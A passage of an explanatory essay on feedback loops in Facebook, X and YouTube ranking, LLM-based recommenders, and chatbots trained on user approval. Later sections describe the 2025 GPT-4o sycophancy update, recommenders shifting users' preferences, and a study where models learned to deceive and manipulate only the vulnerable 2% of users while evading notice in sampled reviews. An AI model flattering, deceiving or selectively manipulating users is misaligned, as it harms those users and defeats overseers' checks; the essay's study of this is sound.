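The people who described this adaptation had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negativity. The Polish figure is also one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15 months it covers began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the autumn of 2017, before the ranking changed. The finding about negative comments and clicks is more persuasive, because it came from Facebook's own data and was unwelcome to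 the company.

Facebook tested the new score on three subsets of users before the launch, but experiments on a small share of users can hardly reveal how publishers will adapt.

### The jump in late 2018

The same delay makes a later break on Facebook interesting. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States. Near the end of 2018, Republican parties began to get many more comments, shares and reactions than Democratic ones. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, an interview with the researchers, gives the number of shares:

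| Shares of local parties' posts | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts rose 3.6-fold and shares of Republican posts 11-fold, although the Democratic parties posted more often in early 2019.

A loop with a threshold could produce this pattern if the company changed the weights in January, partisan posts gradually attracted more comments, and their exposure suddenly rose months later. The midterm elections of November 2018 explain the increase less well than they first seem to, because the gap was still there in the first half of 2019 and Reuning and colleagues found the increase only on Facebook.

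A second change by the company is harder to exclude. Facebook kept adjusting its ranking during 2018, and by the end of September it was using a different balance of social interactions and video in 11 countries. Reuning and colleagues think a ranking change is a possible cause, because the date matches what leaked documents revealed about the algorithm, but they say they can't identify its effect directly. Facebook's own records could show whether it made a relevant change to the American feed that autumn. If it didn't, a threshold would become much more plausible.

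### What news links show about 2018 and 2020

In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) followed 1,231 news websites from January 2017 to December 2020. They fitted a series of straight lines to each measure of engagement to find the months when the slope changed. Engagement fell until the end of 2017, rose until early 2020 and then dropped abruptly. The turning points were close to the 2018 ranking change and a less well documented one in early 2020.

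Fraxanet and colleagues also calculated the monthly ideological gap, the difference between the average political leaning of the news sites conservatives clicked on and those liberals clicked on. It widened moderately around the 2018 change. They suggest that a feedback loop widened it, because people with extreme views comment more, and giving comments more weight makes the posts they like more visible, which brings in more comments. But the gap then narrowed gradually until early 2020. If this loop had passed a threshold in 2018, the gap should have kept growing until something stopped it.

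In 2020 the gap widened sharply, as conservatives clicked more on far-right sites. The loop explains this change less well, because Facebook had apparently just reduced the weight on reshares. Fraxanet and colleagues point out that this would have made comments relatively more important. But the Covid-19 pandemic began in the same month as the probable ranking change, and they don't claim to separate the effects of the two.

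### The cuts to political content and news

In February 2021, Facebook announced that it would show less political content. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) found that this changed the share of political posts less than the 2018 update, which wasn't about politics. They collected 193 million posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They used a language model to label the political posts and a statistical model to predict what would have happened without each change.

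After the 2018 update, the political share was 15.5% higher than predicted over the first year and 22.1% higher over the first four years. Since the second figure includes the first year, the average increase for years two to four must have been about 24%. These increases are relative, so 15.5% would turn a predicted share of 18% into about 21%. After the 2021 cut, the share did not change significantly, and the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent.

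Zaman and colleagues conclude that the 2018 update filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but they counted the posts that pages published, not the posts Facebook showed. The number of political posts barely changed in 2018, so their share was larger because pages published fewer posts about other subjects than the model predicted. This looks like another case of publishers adapting to a ranking rule, quickly at first and then more slowly. The four-year estimate is less reliable than the first-year one because the later years include the pandemic and a presidential election.

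Cuts to news had a large effect on what users did. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) analysed 7.9 billion reactions to posts by 40 American news organizations. The table gives their estimates for an average post in most of the periods they identified.

| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 – March 2021 | 2,397 |
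| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 – June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 – April 2024 | 520 |
| April – December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 – February 2025 | 1,193 |

Reactions fell by 78% from the first period to the lowest. The drops in April 2022 and June 2023 were statistically significant, and both occurred within a few months of announcements that Facebook was showing less news. News organizations posted about as often as before.

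The match in dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Talaga and colleagues list 399 announcements by the company between 2016 and 2025, about one every eight days, so almost any break will fall close to one. Their best evidence is a comparison with 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues. Reactions to these pages rose by 78% over the same period, so people had not simply lost interest in Facebook. The company very probably caused most of the fall in reactions to news, in several steps spread over more than two years, though a reader who saw only the first and last rows of the decline might have taken it for gradual drift.

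The end of the policy offers a rough test for hysteresis. Meta, Facebook's owner, announced in January 2025 that it would stop holding back news, and reactions nearly doubled, to about half their level in 2020–21. But the data end five weeks after the announcement, and the earlier period included a presidential election, when reactions are always high. Reactions may have kept recovering after the data end, so the partial rebound could reflect either hysteresis or an ordinary delay.

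### Twitter and X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and engagement with contentious accounts rose soon afterwards. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) attributes this to an influx of users who sympathized with these accounts and expected looser moderation. The ranking may have added to the increase, but a change in the audience could produce it without a feedback loop.

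*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feeds with chronological ones a few months later, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 American users and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. Ranked posts expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users valued the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

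Milli and colleagues also sorted the same posts by what users said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because users saw fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in the ranked feed.

This is good evidence that engagement-based ranking favours divisive posts, but it covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the tendency was growing. Milli and colleagues add that the ranking may already have changed what authors write and whom users follow. If so, comparing the two feeds would understate its full effect.

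Their timing also coincided with a short, sharp intervention. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) reports that from 13 to 16 February, views of Musk's posts rose to about four standard deviations above their early February level, while views of Joe Biden's posts did not jump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after Biden's message about the Super Bowl did better than his own. Musk's posts received more likes and replies during the four days, but the chance that a viewer would respond did not rise, as one would expect if the company had imposed the extra exposure.

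Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed Milli's data for 376 users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 users and the chronological feeds of 94, a gap that may partly reflect the boost. The ranking generally made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified and how much attention Musk gave them. The ranking may therefore have favoured agitating posts and closeness to Musk rather than political position as such.

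A second break in Musk's figures, in July 2024, is harder to explain. Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement before and after 13 July, the day on which someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump for president:

| Increase after 13 July | Views | Retweets | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 138% | 238% | 186% |
| Other prominent political accounts | 57% | 152% | 130% |

Graham and Andrejevic suspect that X changed its algorithm in Musk's favour, but they say that nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems. Dividing the table's growth in likes by its growth in views gives a rise in likes per view of about 20% for Musk (2.86/2.38) and 46% for the others (2.30/1.57). Retweets per view rose by about 42% and 61%. A boost to exposure alone would not make viewers more responsive, as February 2023 showed, so the political news probably explains part of the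 increase for everyone. Musk's smaller rise in responses per view would fit an additional boost that showed his posts to less interested people, but it would fit equally well if the endorsement had drawn in curious readers who weren't fans. A loop could also have amplified the interest caused by the news. The data ended before the election campaign did, so they include no quiet period in which to see whether the effect faded.

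### What may have held the loops back

New content limits how long any one item can keep its lead. Fraxanet and colleagues found that about 70% of the engagement with a news link came in its first two months on Facebook. This effect is much weaker for types of content than for individual links. Low-quality sites' share of news clicks fell abruptly around both ranking changes, as a group of these sites lost most of its audience. After the 2020 drop, the share soon climbed back to about 30%, largely because people clicked on other low-quality sites.

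There is less evidence that boredom limits feedback loops. Many users told Facebook in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that maximizing social interactions no longer made people open the app more often. Users may have grown tired of the arguments, but nobody seems to have measured this. Disliking posts doesn't necessarily weaken a loop. Twitter's users valued the political posts in the ranked feed less, but Milli and colleagues note that in the company's own tests, the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

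There is firmer evidence that other sources of information damp feedback loops. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran automated accounts on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections and analysed 18 of them. The political slant of each account's feed depended more on whom it followed than on the algorithm, which added a small shift to the right. However, the automated accounts never liked or answered anything, so the system had no responses to learn from. A list of followed accounts can also make a loop's effects last, as it may have done in the field experiment on X. Talaga and colleagues found that visits to the websites of major news organizations stayed fairly stable while reactions on Facebook collapsed. People evidently had other routes to the news, so Facebook's loop controlled only part of what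 they read.

Corrections by the company are the best documented form of damping, and they depend on the company's goals. When Facebook's early tests showed that weakening the boost for reshare chains reduced false content, the company applied the change to civic and health posts. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it noticeably reduced social interactions. A company with this policy will correct loops that add little engagement but not those that add the most.

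### Why outsiders could miss a threshold

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, there is no untreated group to compare with. Talaga and colleagues used non-news pages as a substitute, but a feed has limited space, so showing less news leaves more room for shops and sports leagues. Some of the 78% rise in reactions to those pages may therefore come from the same cuts. Reactions to news fell 78%. If the non-news pages were a fair comparison, the effect on news would be a relative fall of 88%, because 0.22/1.78 is about 0.12. The true effect is probably between 78% and 88%.

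Outsiders also have incomplete data. Fraxanet and colleagues used a dataset that Facebook released to researchers. It includes only links that people shared publicly about 100 times or more, and Facebook adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. In September 2021, it emerged that the American data had left out users whose political leaning Facebook had not classified, who account for more than half of all engagement. Facebook reportedly corrected the error afterwards. Studies that count public reactions also lack full data on exposure, which only the company has. This matters because loop gain depends on how exposure responds to engagement.

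Constant retuning makes even good data hard to interpret. In the weekly figures that Talaga and colleagues analysed, about 98.5% of any deviation from the expected number of reactions carried over to the following week, so half of it would remain after 46 weeks. That persistence could come from a feedback loop with a gain dangerously close to 1, but a company that ranks news lower and keeps it there would produce the same pattern without any loop.

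A rule change can also push a loop over a threshold. Suppose that new weights raise the gain for angry posts from 0.9 to 1.1, and their exposure starts to grow rapidly soon after the release. An observer who compares the dates correctly concludes that the company caused the change, but misses that the loop now continues the growth by itself. Reversing the rule might not reveal this either, because the gain would fall back to 0.9 and the extra exposure would fade. The company would need to try several settings between the old and new weights, each in a separate country or language community so that publishers adapted too, and look for a point where a small increase in the weights has a disproportionately large effect.

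## More capable recommenders, and chatbots trained on user approval

Most of the recommenders described so far predict how someone will respond to the next few items, and they choose from items other people have made. A stronger system might predict more accurately, plan weeks ahead or write the content itself. Each of these changes could alter the feedback loop, so it's unclear how much we can infer about such systems from the record of Facebook, YouTube and X.

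### Making users easier to please

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make those preferences more predictable, because it can then show people items they are likely to click on. Russell suggests that people with more extreme political views click more predictably.

The argument depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of balanced articles and 40% of partisan ones, but seeing a partisan article today raises their partisan click rate to 70% starting tomorrow.

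| Articles shown | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced on both days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Partisan on both days | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A system that maximizes today's clicks shows the balanced article, while one that maximizes clicks over both days shows the partisan article, which earns 0.1 fewer clicks today but leads to 0.2 more tomorrow. The second system only has to learn from past data that one sequence of articles earns more clicks than another, which requires no concept of persuasion.

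Planning over a longer period makes smaller changes worthwhile. Over two days, partisan articles increase total clicks only if the later click rate is above 60%. Over ten days, the system has nine days to recover the first day's loss, so any rate above about 51% is enough.

A short-sighted system can reach the same result by accident, though it has no incentive to cause the change. If it shows the reader one partisan article while exploring, their click rate on such articles rises to 70%, and the system keeps recommending more of them because they are now the best choice.

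Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al. (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds of system in a simulation. The simulated users' tastes could shift, and a recommender could get more engagement from users with certain tastes because they chose less randomly. A third system also planned ahead, but the researchers penalized it for showing items that users would not have valued without its influence.

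| | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, given users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value of the same items, given users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but with items that would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, though less. The penalty reduced the long-run system's engagement by 30%, to only about 8% below that of the short-sighted system.

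A system can also start pursuing the long-run gain without anyone changing its goal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a simple game. In each round, a selfish move scores half a point more than a patient one but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that maximizes only the current round's score should always choose the selfish move, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, learners often became patient, because those that had been patient earlier tended to score higher at selection time.

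A company that tests many versions of a recommender and keeps those with the best engagement after a month may be making a similar selection, even if each version only predicts the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With selection, the recommender became accurate sooner and caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than an equally accurate recommender without selection, and at low accuracies it caused less. This suggests that a system has to predict well before it can exploit the incentive. But the simulation assumes that seeing a topic always increases interest in it, so some change was certain.

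Neither paper observed the effect in a deployed recommender. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice. They also cite work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere in which reinforcement learning, the usual method for planning ahead, improved results on real platforms. The improvement could have come from serving users better, changing their preferences, or both.

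### Recommenders built on language models

Several studies from 2026 test recommenders that use language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes RecLoop, a simulated shop with about 4,900 customers for office products and 19,400 for toys. Each customer is a language model with a profile based on a real Amazon user's history. In each of 15 rounds, every customer sees five products and picks one, and the recommender then retrains on the choices.

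The researchers compared two conventional recommenders, which score each product separately, with two generative ones. A generative recommender generates a short code for a product, as the YouTube model does for videos, starting with a broad part and ending with a detailed one. The overlap in the table is the share of products that two customers' recommendations have in common, calculated as in Chaney's simulation and averaged over all pairs of customers.

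| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient across toys, first → last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 → 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 → 0.76 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 → 0.92 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing what each customer sees and to making customers' recommendations alike. This holds well for office products, but for toys, OneRec ended with more overlap between customers' recommendations than any other recommender. Concentration on popular items increased with all four recommenders, and fastest with the conventional ones. The generative ones still had the highest Gini coefficients at the end because they were so concentrated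 from the first round.

The new effect was that recommendations became concentrated in fewer opening codes. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The opening code selects a broad region of the catalogue, so the system was sending most customers to a few regions while still varying the products within them. An operator who counted only how many different products or shop categories people saw could miss this.

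Larger models kept more variety. After 15 rounds of recommending toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters was using 129 of the 256 possible opening codes, compared with 63 for a version with half a billion. The difference was weaker for office products. This counts against the idea that a more capable recommender must narrow its recommendations more, although a larger model isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not compare the simulated customers' behaviour with that of real customers.

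Most of the changes built up over several rounds. The closest thing to a jump was in OneRec's recommendations for toys, where overlap between customers doubled by the fourth round and then fell most of the way back. If the simulation had stopped at the fourth round, the doubling might have looked like a regime change.

In *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026), the language model can write user profiles, generate extra training data, or choose the recommendations. The simulation starts from real records of films, books and local businesses. In its main version, everyone consumes whatever the system recommends (an adoption rate of 1), and the system retrains on the resulting data five times.

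On all three datasets, systems that used a language model for profiles or extra data favoured popular items more than real users did. The system that used a language model to recommend items directly did not, at least at first. The bias towards popular items then generally increased over the five periods.

Language models also introduced errors that a conventional recommender would not make. When the model wrote profiles of film viewers, it got the occupation wrong for 93% of them, often labeling them film critics, and retraining did not bring the error rate below that level. The model that chose items directly recommended some that did not exist, at rates from 4% for films to 13% for local businesses.

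Park and colleagues also found that the model that chose items directly separated users into two increasingly distant groups, although the groups had nearly identical tastes in film genres. The distance between the groups rose from 3.73 to 9.29. The method makes such a result more likely, because the researchers chose the groups that were furthest apart in the last period and then traced them backwards. But they found little or no growing separation when they applied the same method to a conventional recommender, so the difference between the two recommenders may be real.

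A third finding is less convincing. For 86% to 92% of users, the model gave the most attention to an item it had recommended earlier. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the system increasingly relies on its own output, but the model may simply pay most attention to recent items, all of which it had recommended. When the researchers lowered the adoption rate to 0.5, so that half of the new items were users' real choices, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%, which is roughly what attention to recent items alone would produce.

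The real choices helped. At an adoption rate of 1, the film system's recall (the share of relevant items it found) fell by up to 6% over the five periods. At 0.5, recall rose by 24%. The biases were still present, but generally weaker.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) examined one link of the loop using real viewing histories. The researchers, at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Los Angeles, asked three language models to reorder YouTube's sidebar recommendations to suit each viewer, focusing on people who had been watching right-leaning videos.

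All three models ranked videos that shared the viewer's political leaning higher than YouTube did, and their top tens were less politically varied. Two of them also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos. Such a video had a 48% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other video in YouTube's order, but a 61% or 62% chance with these two models. The third, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, left the chance at about 50%. A simpler method that only compared the text of the videos numerically raised it to 68%, so this effect doesn't require a capable model.

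The researchers then added an instruction to broaden the selection and demote conspiratorial or extreme content. The chance fell to between 24% and 43%, depending on the model, while the order remained at least as relevant to the viewer's history as YouTube's. These percentages are approximate because human reviewers disagreed with more than a third of the classifier's "problematic" labels. But the comparison shows that an operator could greatly change what people see by editing a few sentences. The study can't show whether the effect would grow in a feedback loop, because the models reordered each list only once and were never retrained.

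### A chatbot update that flattered its users

A recommender can only show items that already exist, which limits how well it can match or influence someone, but a chatbot writes a new reply every time. Companies also train chatbots partly on users' approval, which creates a feedback loop much like a recommender's. People rate the replies, the company trains a new version on the ratings, and that version writes the next replies.

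In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

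OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8.

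| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, so it pushes the model towards honesty when the weight on approval is below 60% and towards flattery when it is above 60%. A small change in this weight can therefore reverse the direction of training, even without a feedback loop.

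The GPT-4o episode was an operator-made change, sudden for users because OpenAI had combined several adjustments into one release. The ratings came from people who had used ChatGPT, so the update did include one pass through a feedback loop. OpenAI withdrew it within days, so nobody saw the effect of training the next version on ratings of the flattering one. Restoring the old version removed the new behaviour from the software, but OpenAI did not say in its accounts of the episode whether the update had a lasting effect on any users.

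OpenAI's formal tests did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The episode is good evidence that a company can reverse an obvious fault quickly, but it gives less reason to expect the same for faults that users enjoy and don't notice.

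OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later regret, but by Russell's argument it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies people.

### Targeting a few users

A model may also learn to treat users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

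This may depend on the model's capability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a manipulative reply raises approval by 0.4 points among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lowers it by 0.2 among the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower average approval by about 0.19 points. But a model that manipulates only users it judges vulnerable, and recognizes 90% of those who are, gains approval as long as it misjudges fewer than about 3.7% of the others. Training on approval would therefore discourage manipulation until the model could tell users apart well enough, and then encourage it. A gradual improvement in judging users could thus cause a sudden change in whether training rewards manipulation.

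Such behaviour would be hard to find. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The behaviour would also barely show up in averages. A change of half a standard deviation in 2% of users moves the average for all users by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the field experiments on X or Facebook to detect.

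The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and Carroll present the results as a case study of the risks of training on feedback that a model can manipulate. The study shows what such training can produce but does not measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots. If a company trained a model this way before releasing it, users would encounter the full behaviour from the start, even if the model had learned it gradually.

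### Whether slow drift is reassuring

One view is that how recommenders have behaved so far is good evidence about how stronger systems will behave. Recommenders have already improved a great deal, from matching people who liked the same films to using language models that retrain on hundreds of millions of examples a day. If better prediction made feedback loops unstable, some of these improvements should have caused a runaway change that nobody could explain. Instead, most effects were small or slow, and most sudden breaks followed a decision by the company running the system. When OpenAI released a clearly worse model, it reversed the change within a week.

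Loop gain can rise steadily without much warning. It is roughly the product of three effects: the effect of exposure on behaviour, of behaviour on the system's estimates, and of those estimates on the next exposure. At a gain of 0.6, the loop multiplies a disturbance by 2.5 in total. If a new system strengthens each effect by 10%, the gain rises to about 0.8 and the multiplier to about 5. If it strengthens each by 20%, the gain rises to 1.04 and the disturbance keeps growing until something else stops it. Several generations of stable systems don't rule this out, because they show only that the gain has stayed below 1 so far.

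The opposite view is that results from weak loops are poor evidence about strong ones, because accuracy, adoption and retraining speed will all increase. Higher adoption is the clearest concern. If people follow better recommendations more often, less of the data will come from their independent choices, which are important for damping the loop.

Faster retraining leaves less time to react, even though it doesn't raise the gain. At a gain of 1.1, a disturbance doubles after a little over seven trips around the loop. That takes about seven weeks if a system retrains weekly, and about 36 minutes if it retrains every five minutes and people respond that quickly. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to recognize the problem with GPT-4o.

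The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues simulated each of 200 users twice, once trying to explore and once relying on the recommender. They divided the number of genres recommended to the explorers by the number recommended to the others. This ratio was 1.24 for the most accurate film recommender they reported and 1.35 for random recommendations. They conclude that accurate recommenders are harder to escape.

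That interpretation is doubtful. A random recommender ignores what users do, so exploring can't change its recommendations, and a fair measure of escape should give it a ratio of 1. The explorers probably saw more genres because the researchers also made them more active, so they looked through more pages. Feng and colleagues also found that the variety of recommendations levelled off in later rounds for both explorers and non-explorers, which doesn't suggest a gain above 1.

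Greater accuracy may weaken one of the two main kinds of loop and strengthen the other. In a loop that works through the data, an item rises because the system overestimates it after a few lucky clicks. A system that already had accurate estimates of what people like would hardly change them after those clicks, so accuracy weakens this loop. A loop that works through people's tastes can occur even when the system's estimates are correct. If interest grows with exposure, a system that finds someone's strongest interests sooner also strengthens them sooner, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. Whether a more accurate recommender is more stable therefore depends on how easily exposure changes what people want, which existing experiments measure only over weeks.

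Past recommenders are thus a better guide to stronger systems of the same kind than to systems that plan for long-run engagement or write their own content, which have little or no track record. Some of the opinion models stayed stable because people in them could not become more extreme than the most extreme article available, and a system that writes its own content removes that limit.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

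A platform could measure the loop gain of each new recommender before replacing the old one. It would give the same randomly chosen videos extra exposure under both systems and let each system retrain only on its own users' responses. If the gain stayed near 0.5 over several generations, that would support extrapolating from the past record. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 would be a warning, even if users had noticed nothing. The platform would need to repeat the test at different adoption rates.

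To find out whether tastes have changed, researchers have to separate what people want from what the system shows them. They could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on the next click or one trained on engagement over several months, then later have both groups choose from the same neutral list. If the groups chose differently, the recommender would have changed what people want. If they chose alike but the long-run recommender got more engagement, it would probably be serving them better. The researchers could also ask new users whose tastes match the original users' starting tastes to rate what each system now recommends. Carroll and colleagues made a similar comparison in their simulation and found that the long-run system's recommendations had almost no value by users' original standards.

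A chatbot company could train several generations of a model on volunteers' ratings, each on ratings of the one before, and measure flattery after every round. If flattery levelled off, the loop would be damped at that level of capability. The company could then repeat the test with a larger model and the same reward weights to see whether flattery levelled off at a higher point or kept rising. It should report results separately for the users who seem easiest to influence, since the average across all users could stay flat while the model learned to manipulate a few of them.
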